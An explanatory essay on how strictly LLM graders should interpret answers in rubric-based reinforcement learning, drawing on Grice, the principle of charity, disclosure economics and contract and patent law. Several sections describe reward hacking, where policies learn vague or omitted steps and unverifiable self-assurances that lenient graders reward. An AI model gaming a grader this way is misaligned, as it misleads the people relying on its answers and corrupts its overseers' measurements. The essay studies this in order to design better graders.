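# How Charitably an Automated Grader Should Read an Answer

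## What a grader must decide when an answer leaves something unsaid

Automated grading is the scoring of written answers by a computer program, called a grader or judge. In artificial intelligence research, the answers usually come from a language model (a program that generates text), and the grader is often a language model too. Researchers use graders to measure how good a model is and to train models by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and a grader whose scores serve as its reward is called a training grader.

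Grading some answers takes little judgement, because a program can compare a number with an answer key or run code against tests. Medical advice and household instructions can't be checked this way, so developers write a rubric for them, a list of requirements (criteria) that the grader scores one by one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes how they extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. Many developers use both kinds of check. In the training system that *Thomson* (2026) describes, fixed programs check citation formats and exact-match puzzles, while model judges score the completeness and style of reports.

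Answers seldom repeat a criterion word for word, so a grader needs a reading standard, a rule for how much unstated meaning it may credit or hold against an answer. A generous standard gives credit to good answers that are loosely worded, but a policy may learn to leave things vague or unsaid. A strict standard prevents this but also rejects some good answers.

### Three answers and four readings

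Suppose someone asks how to replace a kitchen tap, and the rubric contains the criterion "Says to shut the main water valve before removing the tap". Three answers come in:

- Answer A: "Shut the main valve, then unscrew the tap."
- Answer B: "With the water off, unscrew the tap."
- Answer C: "Unscrew the tap carefully so you don't flood the kitchen."

A literal reading credits only what the words state. An ordinary-reader reading credits whatever the intended reader would understand from the question and the answer alone. A charitable reading picks whichever possible meaning of the words makes the answer most correct. An adverse reading resolves unclear wording against the writer.

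| Reading | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ordinary reader | Pass | Probably pass | Fail |
| Charitable | Pass | Pass | Fail, unless the grader supplies the step |
| Adverse | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Answer A passes under every reading, even though it omits the word "water" and uses "unscrew" where the criterion uses "removing", because even a literal reading compares meanings. String matching is stricter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grader errors, gives the example of a checker that may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

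Answer B is the contested case. It describes the water as off but doesn't tell the reader to turn it off or mention a valve. Most people standing at a sink would still take it as an instruction to turn the water off first, but they might not use the main valve. Many kitchens have a smaller shut-off valve under the sink, and a reader who closed that one would have followed Answer B faithfully without doing what the criterion names. The ordinary-reader verdict therefore depends on a guess about which valve the reader would close. A grader resolves that doubt in the answer's favour under the charitable reading and against it under the adverse reading.

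Answer C mentions the risk of flooding but leaves out the precaution, which is to shut the main valve first. A plumber would know to do this, but the person who asked may not. The words "carefully so you don't flood the kitchen" can hardly be read to mean "shut the main valve first", so a grader that passes Answer C is adding the missing step from its own knowledge of plumbing rather than interpreting the answer.

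On this criterion the literal and adverse readings give the same verdicts, but they differ once a rubric also contains penalties. Suppose a second criterion deducts points if an answer "tells the reader to unscrew the tap with the water on". Read literally, Answer C contains no such instruction and loses nothing. An adverse reader would deduct the points because the answer starts with the unscrewing and never mentions the water supply.

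### From a verdict to a reward

A model grader is a language model working from written instructions. It takes the question, the answer, and either a reference answer or a rubric, and returns a verdict. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the grader receives all the criteria for a question in a single call and returns a short explanation and a true-or-false judgement for each. The reward is the fraction of the total weight that belongs to criteria judged in the answer's favour. A criterion that describes a fault counts in the answer's favour when the grader finds the fault absent.

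A single reading decision can change the reward substantially. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose the tap criterion is essential and Answer B satisfies the other two criteria, one important and one optional. Its reward is then 1.0 if the grader accepts "with the water off" and 0.5 if it does not. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. That variant trained the best policies overall, but it leaves no separate verdict on the tap criterion to inspect. Their formulation treats a check against a single known answer as a rubric with one criterion.

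The reward then has to change the policy. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy produces several answers to the same question, 64 in that work and 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. The grader scores each, and the procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

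advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the three tap answers are joined by a fourth, D, "Unscrew the tap with a spanner", and the tap criterion is the whole rubric. Under a literal reading, only A earns a reward, so A gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If the grader also accepts B, then A and B get +1 each, and C and D get −1 each. If the grader also supplies the missing step for C, then A, B and C get +0.58 each and D gets −1.73, so the update pushes the policy towards C as strongly as towards A. If the grader passed all four, the policy would learn nothing from this group, because no answer would score above the average.

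### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance (or false positive) gives credit to an answer that does not deserve it, and a false rejection (or false negative) denies credit to one that does. Whether passing Answer B is an error depends on what the rubric's author wanted. If the author wanted the instruction spelled out, a pass is a false acceptance, but if the author wanted a dry kitchen, a fail may be a false rejection. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about grading in general, arguing that error rates presuppose an intended reward and that settling on one "is already a choice".

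Published figures also have different denominators. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as wrong answers accepted, divided by all wrong answers. The percentages that Mahmoud and colleagues report for their graders are shares of all verdicts, and together with the rate of agreement they add up to 100. For training, the share of accepted answers that are wrong matters at least as much, because accepted answers are the ones that are rewarded.

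Suppose the policy gives 1,000 answers and 100 are correct. A lenient grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of correct ones. A strict grader accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones.

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 900 | 180 | 18 |
| Correct answers accepted, of 100 | 98 | 70 |
| All answers accepted | 278 | 88 |
| Share of rewards going to wrong answers | 65% | 20% |

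The lenient grader rejects four in five wrong answers, but nearly two thirds of its rewards still go to wrong answers because they are so common. If half of the answers were correct, the same two graders would give 17% and 3% of their rewards to wrong answers.

Strict grading also has a drawback when accuracy is low. With 16 independent answers per question and a one-in-ten chance that each is correct, about 18% of groups contain no correct answer. The share of groups with no rewarded correct answer is about 19% under the lenient grader and 31% under the strict one. The additional groups under the strict grader contain at least one correct answer, but none that is rewarded.

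The share of accepted answers that are wrong can differ greatly from the grader's error rate. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports shares from about 20% to about 78% for several kinds of check. On one set of hard programming problems, the tests caught 88% of a small model's wrong programs, yet 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong, because the model solved only about 14% of those problems even with 16 attempts. On olympiad mathematics, a language model grader caught only 9 to 13% of wrong solutions, but a smaller share of the solutions it accepted were wrong, around 45%, because the model being graded got many more of those problems right.

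### Measuring a fixed model and training a changing one

When a grader only measures, its errors need not do much damage. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from epidemiology, where tests for a disease have the same two kinds of error:

true accuracy = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

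The lenient grader above accepts 27.8% of answers, and (0.278 − 0.20) ÷ 0.78 gives 10%. The strict grader accepts 8.8%, and (0.088 − 0.02) ÷ 0.68 also gives 10%. Anyone who knows a grader's error rates can therefore recover the true rate from its results. In practice, the error rates are estimated from a sample that people have also graded, and they have to hold for the model being evaluated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when a judge's error rates differ between two models and the analyst applies one correction to both, the comparison can favor the worse model with high confidence.

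The correction can't undo the effect of grading errors on training, because it fixes an average, while the policy learns from individual rewards. By the time anyone computes the average, the policy has already learned from the undeserved rewards. How much harm they do depends on which wrong answers receive them. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which affect wrong answers regardless of content, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer, and either kind could produce a false acceptance rate of 20%.

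If the lenient grader's errors are random, a wrong answer earns 0.2 on average, which is below the overall average of 0.278, so training generally makes wrong answers less likely. Suppose instead that the 180 accepted wrong answers all resemble Answer C, which hints at a precaution without giving it, and that the grader accepts every answer of that type. Those answers earn 1.0, while correct answers earn 0.98 on average, so training slightly favors answers like Answer C over correct ones.

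As it does so, the grader's error rate changes, even though the grader is the same. If answers of C's type double from 18% to 36% of the total while correct answers stay at 10%, the grader accepts 40% of wrong answers, up from 20%, and 45.8% of all answers. An analyst still using the old error rates would estimate the policy's accuracy at 33%, when it is still 10%.

In this way, an error that is harmless in measurement can grow in training. Xu and colleagues describe accepted wrong answers as "attractors" for the policy, and Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts. In experiments with rubric graders, policies have received more and more reward for content they left unstated. DeepSeekMath's developers had already warned that an old reward model may not be good enough for the current policy, and they retrained theirs as the policy changed. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye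 (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured their model graders' accuracy throughout training on the policy's current outputs.

Errors that a lenient grader rewards can grow during training, but some don't. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) analyses a programming run in which false acceptances made up 8.82% of the rewarded answers, yet the policy did not learn to exploit them. Leniency towards a wrong answer compounds only if the policy can recognise and repeat that kind of answer, and leaving out a step is about as easy to repeat as anything a policy could learn.

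### Unclear answers and unclear criteria

The doubt can also lie in the criterion. Imagine an answer E: "Close the valve under the sink, then unscrew the tap." The answer is clear, but the grader can't tell whether the criterion's author insisted on the main valve or would accept any valve that stops the water. Reading the answer more charitably or more severely won't settle that.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) separates two ways a criterion can be unclear. It can be ambiguous, with several distinct meanings, or vague, with a clear meaning but an unclear boundary. More detailed wording helps with ambiguity but often leaves vagueness in place. If a criterion requires a "clear warning about flooding", some warnings will always be only moderately clear, and the grader must decide whether they pass. A rubric can also fail to determine which response wins even when the verdict on each criterion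 is indisputable. In a travel-planning example from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), one response wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another. Where the rubric gave no rule for such conflicts, judges without step-by-step reasoning made one up, typically that the response passing more criteria wins.

Both kinds of doubt can arise in the same script. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a case from the Thai bar examination in which three examiners and three model judges all understood the answer and agreed on which citation the candidate had failed to name. They disagreed over the mark because the regulations did not cover that omission. One examiner read the rules strictly, two marked generously, and the models' marks fell in between.

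Rewriting an unclear criterion may only make graders agree more with one another. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model reworded parts of rubrics to reduce disagreement within a panel of judges, and the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. One possible reason is that human raters follow unwritten conventions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives the example of essays by language learners, which raters mark against what learners usually produce, while a model judge may apply the scale as written. The same data would also fit a general tendency of the models to give few top marks.

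## How readers infer unstated meaning, and when a writer can exploit it

Readers routinely supply what a writer has left out, and they usually get it right. The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained this by a "cooperative principle": people in a conversation expect each other's remarks to suit its accepted purpose. Grice spelled the principle out in four groups of maxims:

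- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

In one of Grice's examples, a stranded driver tells a passer-by that the car is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver infers that it is probably open and sells petrol. Grice calls this kind of unstated message a conversational implicature.

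According to Grice, a speaker implies something unstated only if three conditions hold. The listener can presume that the speaker is cooperating, the speaker's words fit that presumption only if the speaker believes the unstated thing, and the speaker expects the listener to be able to work this out. The listener must also be able to replace any hunch about the unstated meaning with an argument.

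Someone asking how to replace a tap has probably not turned the water off yet, so the opening phrase of Answer B ("With the water off, unscrew the tap") would be pointless unless the writer wanted them to do so. The reader can easily work that out, so Answer B conveys the instruction without stating it. Answer C ("Unscrew the tap carefully so you don't flood the kitchen") fails the second condition because it makes sense as advice to work slowly, and the reader doesn't have to suppose that the writer had a valve in mind.

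It is still unclear which valve Answer B refers to. Grice accepts that a remark may make sense under any of several suppositions, and that the speaker has then implied only that one or another of them is true. Answer B would therefore imply only "shut the main valve or some other valve that stops the water", which doesn't meet the criterion. The maxim of Quantity may even count against the answer. Grice imagines two people planning a trip through France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." A cooperative speaker who knew the town would have named it, so the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know. By the same reasoning, whoever wrote Answer B either didn't know which valve to close or thought it made no difference.

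A speaker can also cancel an implicature. If someone says that a man went into a house and found a tortoise inside the front door, listeners assume that the house was not the man's own. If the speaker then adds that it was, they will be surprised, but the speaker hasn't contradicted himself. They had assumed that he was being as specific as a cooperative person would be, and they now drop that assumption. Answer B could likewise continue, "If you're quick, you can also do it with the water on." Answer A says to shut the main valve, so it could not go on to tell the reader to leave it open without contradicting itself.

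Hinting is safer than stating because a speaker's words can be true even when what they imply is false. A writer who only hints at a step gets credit if the reader infers the right one, and still hasn't said anything false if the reader infers the wrong one. Grice notes that a speaker who quietly breaks a conversational maxim may mislead people.

These inferences depend on having some reason to presume cooperation. Davies (2000) argues that linguists have misused Grice's cooperative principle by taking cooperation in the everyday sense of helpfulness, when Grice was concerned with rationality. Grice hoped to show that anyone who wants to give or receive information has an interest in following the maxims, but he was unsure he could prove it. In another of his examples, two people mending a car may each plan to drive off and leave the other stranded, but they still pass each other the right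 screws because each needs the car to run. On this view, readers can rely on the maxims to the extent that the writer gains from being understood. A policy's reward, however, depends on the grader's verdict, so the policy can gain from an answer that the reader would not have understood if the grader accepts it.

### Charity and humanity

Grice's account concerns what a reader may presume about a writer's purposes, while the principle of charity concerns the writer's beliefs. The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle in 1959, and Siantonas (2023), a doctoral thesis on interpretation, traces its history from there. Wilson imagined a man called Charles who makes five statements about "Caesar": that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a certain Latin construction, and was married to Boudica. The first four are true of Julius Caesar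 and the last is true of someone else. Wilson's rule is to pick the person who makes the most statements true, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

In 1960, W. V. O. Quine used a more cautious version of the principle of charity. He imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter. If the translation makes a whole community contradict itself in elementary logic, the linguist should suspect the translation, because a translator's mistake is more likely than silliness on that scale. Siantonas compares this with David Hume's argument about miracles, which also depends on which of two unlikely things is less unlikely. Donald Davidson then applied charity to everything a speaker says and believes. If Kurt says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, an interpreter concludes that the words mean "it is raining", which presumes that Kurt is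 usually right about the weather. A guide from Lander University divides Davidson's principle into coherence, where the interpreter looks for logical consistency in the speaker's thought, and correspondence, where the interpreter assumes that the speaker is responding to the same features of the world as the interpreter would.

Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, stresses that Wilson's principle of charity differs significantly from Quine's and Davidson's. The charitable reading of an answer is closest to Wilson's. But Wilson counted truths to find out whom Charles, the speaker in his example, was talking about, and the method still left Charles with a false belief. A grader has to find out whether the answer is correct, so if it picks the meaning that makes the answer most correct, it assumes part of what it has to establish.

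Quine's reason for charity is also weaker here, because it applies where misunderstanding is likely and gross error is rare. A grader and a policy normally share a language, and the policy may be wrong most of the time, as the small model was on the hard programming problems that Xu and colleagues studied. When errors are that common, the grader needs no special explanation for a mistaken answer.

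Richard Grandy proposed an alternative in 1973, the principle of humanity. Under this principle, an interpreter attributes to a speaker the beliefs and desires that a person would plausibly have in the speaker's circumstances, including mistaken beliefs. Suppose Answer F says, "Turn the main valve anticlockwise until it stops, then unscrew the tap." Valves normally close clockwise, but a closing valve turns anticlockwise when seen from behind. An interpreter who chooses the reading with the most true statements would therefore assume that view and judge Answer F correct. An interpreter following the principle of humanity would consider what someone giving this advice had in mind. That person was probably picturing a reader who faces the valve, and people do mix up the two directions. On this reading Answer F is wrong, and anyone who follows it will open the valve fully and then remove the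 tap.

Davidson's version is arguably closer to Grandy's than to Wilson's in this case, because applying correspondence also means considering what the writer was picturing. But both principles concern the writer's mind, and a grader scoring advice usually needs to know what reached the reader. A writer may well have meant "shut the main valve" without getting it across.

### Shared knowledge and the grader's extra knowledge

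In Grice's account, a listener works out an implicature from the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge. The listener also relies on both sides having all of this and assuming that the other does too. Linguists and philosophers call this shared knowledge common ground. A plumber who tells another plumber to "swap the tap" also conveys that the water must be off, but the same words don't convey this to a tenant who has never needed to find a valve.

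A grader with a reference answer or a rubric has information outside the common ground of the writer and the person who asked. When Answer C appears beside the criterion "Says to shut the main water valve before removing the tap", the grader can easily connect flooding with the valve, but the person at the sink has only Answer C. Grice describes two adults who speak obscurely in front of a child so that they understand each other and the child does not. Similarly, a policy that writes for a well-informed grader can produce an answer that the grader understands and the person who asked does not. The grader then gives credit for help that nobody received. Researchers have measured how often this error occurs in rubric-based training.

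Hiding the reference answer would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a language model's training covers more about plumbing than most people who ask about taps know. The mismatch can also make a grader too harsh. If the person had written, "I've shut the main valve, what next?", Answer D, "Unscrew the tap with a spanner", would be a complete reply, but a grader that uses only the criterion and the answer would wrongly mark it down.

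### What an omission reveals

Readers draw conclusions from what a writer leaves out as well as from what the writer says. In a famous example from Grice, a teacher recommends a former pupil for a philosophy post by writing only that the pupil's English is excellent and attendance at tutorials was regular. The reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy, because the teacher knows the pupil's work, knows that the reader wants to hear about it, and so must have a reason for leaving it out.

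How much an omission reveals depends on what writers expect it to cost them. Suppose 60% of writers know that the valve has to be shut. Half of those who know leave the point out, and those who don't know always leave it out. Of 100 answers, 30 omit the point although the writer knew it, and 40 omit it because the writer didn't. The chance that the writer of an answer without the point knew it is 30 ÷ 70, or 43%. Other reactions to omissions would change that figure:

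| How writers respond to the grading | Knew and omitted | Did not know | Chance that a silent writer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of those who know omit the point | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| Omission is free, and all who know omit it | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Omission always costs marks, and all who know state it | 0 | 40 | 0% |

The same omission supports three different conclusions about the writer. In the middle row, the probability that the writer knew the point equals the share of all writers who knew it, so the omission gives no information about whether this writer did.

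Suppose a grader credits an omitted point whenever the writer more likely than not knew it. The chance that a writer who omitted the point knew it passes 50% once more than two thirds of informed writers leave it out. Above two thirds, the grader gives credit, so informed writers have no reason to start stating the point, and the chance rises towards 60%. Below two thirds, the grader refuses credit, informed writers start stating the point, and the chance falls to zero. Either pattern sustains itself once established. As more informed writers omit the point, the grader's guess that they knew it becomes more accurate, but the answers become less useful. In the generous pattern, 60% of the writers the grader credits did know the point, but none of their readers learns about the valve.

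### Why sceptical readers make writers speak

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers how far scepticism can push writers to disclose what they know. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each writer knows their own quality, can prove it without effort or expense, and wants the reader to rate it as highly as possible.

If readers took silence to mean average quality, they would rate every silent writer at 50 out of 100. Writers above 50 would then do better by disclosing. That would leave only the lower half silent, with an average of 25, so everyone between 25 and 50 would have a reason to disclose too. The average of the silent group would fall to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a writer at 0 had nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, explain that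 unravelling also happens when writers may be vague. If a writer discloses only "between 60 and 100", a sceptical reader assumes 60, because a writer at 70 could have said "between 70 and 100".

The result needs claims that readers can check, disclosure that costs nothing, and a motive that readers know. Readers must also be sceptical and must know that the writer has something to disclose. Relaxing one assumption at a time on the same scale leaves some writers silent:

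| Change to the assumptions | Who stays silent |
|---|---|
| None | Only a writer at 0 |
| Disclosing costs the writer 10 points | Writers below 20 |
| 43% of readers take silence to mean average quality | Writers below about 30 |
| Half of the writers have no evidence to show | The rest, if below about 41 |

In the second row, a writer at 20 who discloses gets 10 after the cost of disclosure. Silent writers below 20 also average 10, so this writer is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. In the last row, a low-quality writer can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has nothing to disclose.

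A written answer meets several of these conditions. A grader can check whether the answer names the main valve, the policy loses little by naming it unless training penalises length, and the policy gains from a high score. Treating an omitted point as missing should therefore push a policy towards stating what it can. Some legal rules similarly count silence against a party who could have spoken. The last condition often fails, because a policy may omit a point it could not have supplied. This is a serious objection to using omissions to measure what a policy knows. It matters less where the mark is for what the reader learns from the answer, since the reader is equally uninformed whether or not the policy could have supplied the point.

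The outcome is different when nobody can check the writer's claims. Economists call this cheap talk, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed it in 1982. On the same scale from 0 to 100, suppose a writer knows the quality but can't prove it, and wants the reader's estimate to be 10 points too high. Exact claims are useless, because every writer would exaggerate. At best the writer can send one of two messages, "low" for quality below 30 and "high" for quality above it, which the reader takes to mean 15 and 65. A writer at exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, and both messages miss that by 25 points, so writers below 30 do better with "low" and writers above 30 do better with "high". If the writer wants an estimate 25 or more points too high, the reader can't learn anything from any message.

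A grader can see whether an answer includes the instruction "Shut the main valve," but if it sees only the text, it often can't verify claims in the same answer such as "I have checked these steps" or "This covers every safety precaution." A careless answer can include such claims as easily as a careful one, so if they earn reward, they soon stop distinguishing the two.

### How people read silence and vagueness

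Human readers are less sceptical than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the prediction in a laboratory game. Senders chose whether to reveal private information, and receivers responded to what they saw or to the sender's silence. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld closely followed those beliefs. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

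Deversi and colleagues built on this design and added vague messages. They ran eight sessions in Munich with 158 people. Each person was either a sender or a receiver for all 15 rounds and played each round with a randomly chosen partner. The sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5, each equally likely. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. In one version, with 80 people, the sender could send any range containing the true number. In the other, with 78 people, the sender could only reveal the exact number or say nothing. Both players learned the true number and the guess after every round.

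Most senders who could be vague did what the theory predicts and sent a range from their own number up to 5. A sender with a 3, for example, typically sent "3 to 5". Those with a 0 or a 1 most often said nothing. The study measures each guess by its position in the range the message left open, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Silence leaves the whole range from 0 to 5 open.

| | Ranges allowed | Exact number or silence |
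|---|---|---|
| Share of senders who disclosed something | 75% | 51.5% |
| Average position of the true number | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Average position of the guess | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Average position of the guess, rounds 1–5 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Average position of the guess, rounds 11–15 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Receivers guessed too high in both versions. When they were given a range, their guesses clustered at the bottom, where a sceptical reader would guess, and in the middle, where a reader who ignored the sender's motive would guess. Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of receivers as sophisticated and the rest, who chose the middle more often, as naive. Receivers in both versions became more sceptical with practice but still guessed too high on average in the last five rounds.

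A fully sceptical reader, who always guessed the bottom, would also have been slightly wrong, because some senders were vaguer than they needed to be and the true number was on average a little higher. Reading unclear answers adversely carries the same risk whenever the vagueness has an innocent cause. Deversi and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes use vague language to convey real uncertainty, and that forcing them to be precise could then make readers overconfident.

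Requiring exact numbers brought naive receivers' guesses about a quarter of a point closer to the truth. Sophisticated receivers did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The improvement across all rounds and receivers was not significant either. It became significant, at 0.16 of a point, when the analysis included only the 70% of rounds in which senders followed the predicted strategy. Deversi and colleagues chose that restriction after seeing the first result, so it is weaker evidence than the finding for naive receivers. Their model independently predicts a benefit. With 43% naive receivers, the average squared error is 0.99 when senders may be vague and 0.66 when they must be exact or silent, and requiring exactness reduces the error for any share of naive receivers.

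Some product testers already apply a rule of this kind. Germany's main consumer-testing organisation, Stiftung Warentest, gives products both an exact mark and a category such as "very good", and doesn't let companies advertise the category without the mark.

Deversi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which readers were less trusting and senders ended up disclosing everything after enough rounds. Those experiments used several receivers and auctions, which could explain the difference. They also describe an experiment in which senders had to reveal their number but could present it as a long sum. Senders with low numbers made the sums more complex, and some receivers were fooled because they overestimated their ability to work them out.

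These results come from people guessing numbers in a laboratory, so the error rates don't directly measure how model graders read prose. The scale is still useful for comparing reading standards. When a sender with a 2 sends "2 to 5", a sceptical reader guesses 2 and a naive one guesses 3.5. A charitable reader guesses 5, the best number in the range, and is therefore more generous than the readers Deversi and colleagues call naive. If every reader were this generous, any sender could get the top guess by sending a range that ends in 5, and the guesses would be unrelated to the senders' numbers.

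### A policy as a strategic writer

The senders in these experiments wanted money, formed beliefs about the receivers and adjusted when the receivers changed. When senders had to be exact or stay silent, the share of those with a 2 who revealed it rose from 21% in the first five rounds to 67% in the last five, as receivers came to trust silence less. A policy under training can change in the same direction without any belief about the grader, because training makes better-rewarded answers more frequent.

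Training favours vague answers only if they score higher on average than clear ones, so a grader that passes both equally often favours neither. Vague answers can score higher because specific ones risk getting a detail wrong. Suppose a policy gives 16 answers to a question about which valve to close. Eight name a valve, six of them correctly, and eight say only "with the water off". A charitable grader passes the six correct answers and all eight vague ones. Under the GRPO formula, each passing answer has an advantage of +0.38 and each of the two wrong ones −2.65. The answers that name a valve therefore average −0.38, against +0.38 for the vague ones, and training shifts the policy towards vagueness even though three quarters of its specific answers were right. If the grader passes only the six correct answers, the specific answers average +0.77 and the vague ones −0.77, so training shifts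 the policy towards specific answers instead.

The comparison with a strategic writer fails in two ways, both of which make a charitable training grader easier to exploit than a human reader. First, unravelling starts with the best writers, who disclose because readers would otherwise rate them as average. But on a pass-or-fail criterion, a vague answer that passes already gets full marks, so even a policy that knows which valve to close gains nothing by naming it. Second, human receivers became more sceptical because they saw the true number after every round. A grader with fixed instructions gets no such feedback, so it will keep reading the policy's vague answers just as generously.

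## Legal rules for reading unclear words

Courts, patent offices and banks also read documents whose writers would gain from a generous reading. They often can't find out what a writer meant, so the law has rules for who loses out when the words stay unclear. Some of these rules are harsh on the writer and others are forgiving, and the reasons lawyers give for the difference apply only partly to graders.

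### Reading against the drafter

When a contract term has more than one reasonable meaning, courts generally prefer the meaning that works against the party who supplied the words. The rule appears in section 206 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of US contract law that judges often follow. Lawyers call the rule contra proferentem, Latin for "against the one who puts forward". Suppose an insurer covers damage from "burst pipes" and the flexible hose behind a tap splits. If a reasonable reader could count the hose as a pipe, the insurer pays.

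A grader can use the rule only to choose among reasonable meanings. Answer B ("With the water off, unscrew the tap") could reasonably refer to the main valve or to the valve under the sink, so a grader applying the rule would assume it means the valve that the criterion does not name, and fail the answer. Answer C ("Unscrew the tap carefully so you don't flood the kitchen") fails even without the rule, because none of its reasonable meanings includes shutting a valve.

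Lord Mustill gave one reason for the rule in a 1996 appeal, quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Contra proferentem*. He reasoned that people who propose wording have presumably looked after their own interests, so if their words leave it doubtful whether they were to have some benefit, they probably were not. Grice's reader draws a similar inference from the teacher's thin reference. Another reason is fairness. The law firm Goldberg Segalla reports that in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the US Supreme Court traced the rule mainly to the parties' unequal bargaining strength.

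According to *Construction Against The Draftsman*, an account of New York law, judges should read unclear words against their drafter only after every other aid to interpretation has failed. They apply this rule mostly to standard forms that one side supplied, and it should not control a contract that both sides negotiated. A grader that followed the same order would first ask what the intended reader would understand from the question and the answer, and would read the answer against its writer only if real doubt remained.

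*Flipping the Script* (Horton, 2009) defends a strict version of contra proferentem for standard forms, but concedes that courts have struggled to explain the rule and that some states had begun to abandon it under academic criticism. The Supreme Court relied on a related objection in *Lamps Plus*. An employee wanted to bring a group claim in arbitration, and the company's arbitration agreement was unclear about whether he could. A lower court read the agreement against the company, which had written it, and the Supreme Court reversed. Inside Privacy's *U.S. Supreme Court Affirms the Necessity of Express Authorization for Class Arbitration* reports that the Court treated contra proferentem as a rule of "last resort". The rule assigns a loss without establishing what the parties agreed to, and the majority thought that group arbitration required actual agreement. SCOTUSblog reports that Justice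 Elena Kagan, dissenting, called the rule "as even-handed as contract rules come", because it would have favoured the company if the employee had written the contract.

The majority's point matters for a grader that only measures, because a fail under an adverse reading doesn't establish that readers would have misunderstood the answer. A count of such fails therefore overstates how often they would. A training grader also affects how later answers are worded, so it can be useful for it to hold unclear wording against the writer.

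Grading also involves two writers, the policy that writes the answer and the developer who writes the criterion. A grader that follows the rule and reads Answer B against the policy would also read an unclear criterion against the developer. Answer E ("Close the valve under the sink, then unscrew the tap") would then pass if the criterion could reasonably mean any valve that stops the water.

### Patent claims before and after the grant

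A patent ends with numbered claims that each define something other people may not make, use or sell without permission. Applicants want claims broad enough to stop competitors. But a claim that covers something already known is invalid, so applicants faced with earlier work often argue that their words mean something narrower.

The manual for US patent examiners requires them to give each claim its broadest reasonable interpretation. This is harder on the applicant than a narrow reading, because the more a claim covers, the more likely it is to overlap with earlier work. The USPTO's *Claim Interpretation; Broadest Reasonable Interpretation* (2019) illustrates this with a claim to a method of analysing data from a gas. The examiner objected that the words also covered a person working with pencil and paper. The applicant wanted the claim limited to machines, but the claim didn't mention a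 machine, and the court refused to add that limit from elsewhere in the application.

The rule exists because the applicant can still change the words. Judge Pauline Newman (1990), in *In Re Alex Zletz*, wrote that examiners should use this stage to find ambiguities, test how broad the language is and insist on clearer wording. Alex Zletz had claimed "normally solid polypropylene", a type of plastic. The patent office's appeal board read unwritten limits into those words, narrowing them to a form of the plastic over which he had already lost a contest about who invented it first. Newman held that the board should have taken the words at their full breadth. Zletz still lost, because he had not shown that he had invented anything as broad as his claim.

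The reading must still be reasonable to someone who works in the field. The manual describes a claim to a method that would "restore hair growth". The board took this to mean returning the hair to its original state. An appeal court disagreed, because a skilled reader would expect more hair but not necessarily a full head of it. In another case the board treated a crushed rigid foam as a "flexible" one, and the court rejected that reading too.

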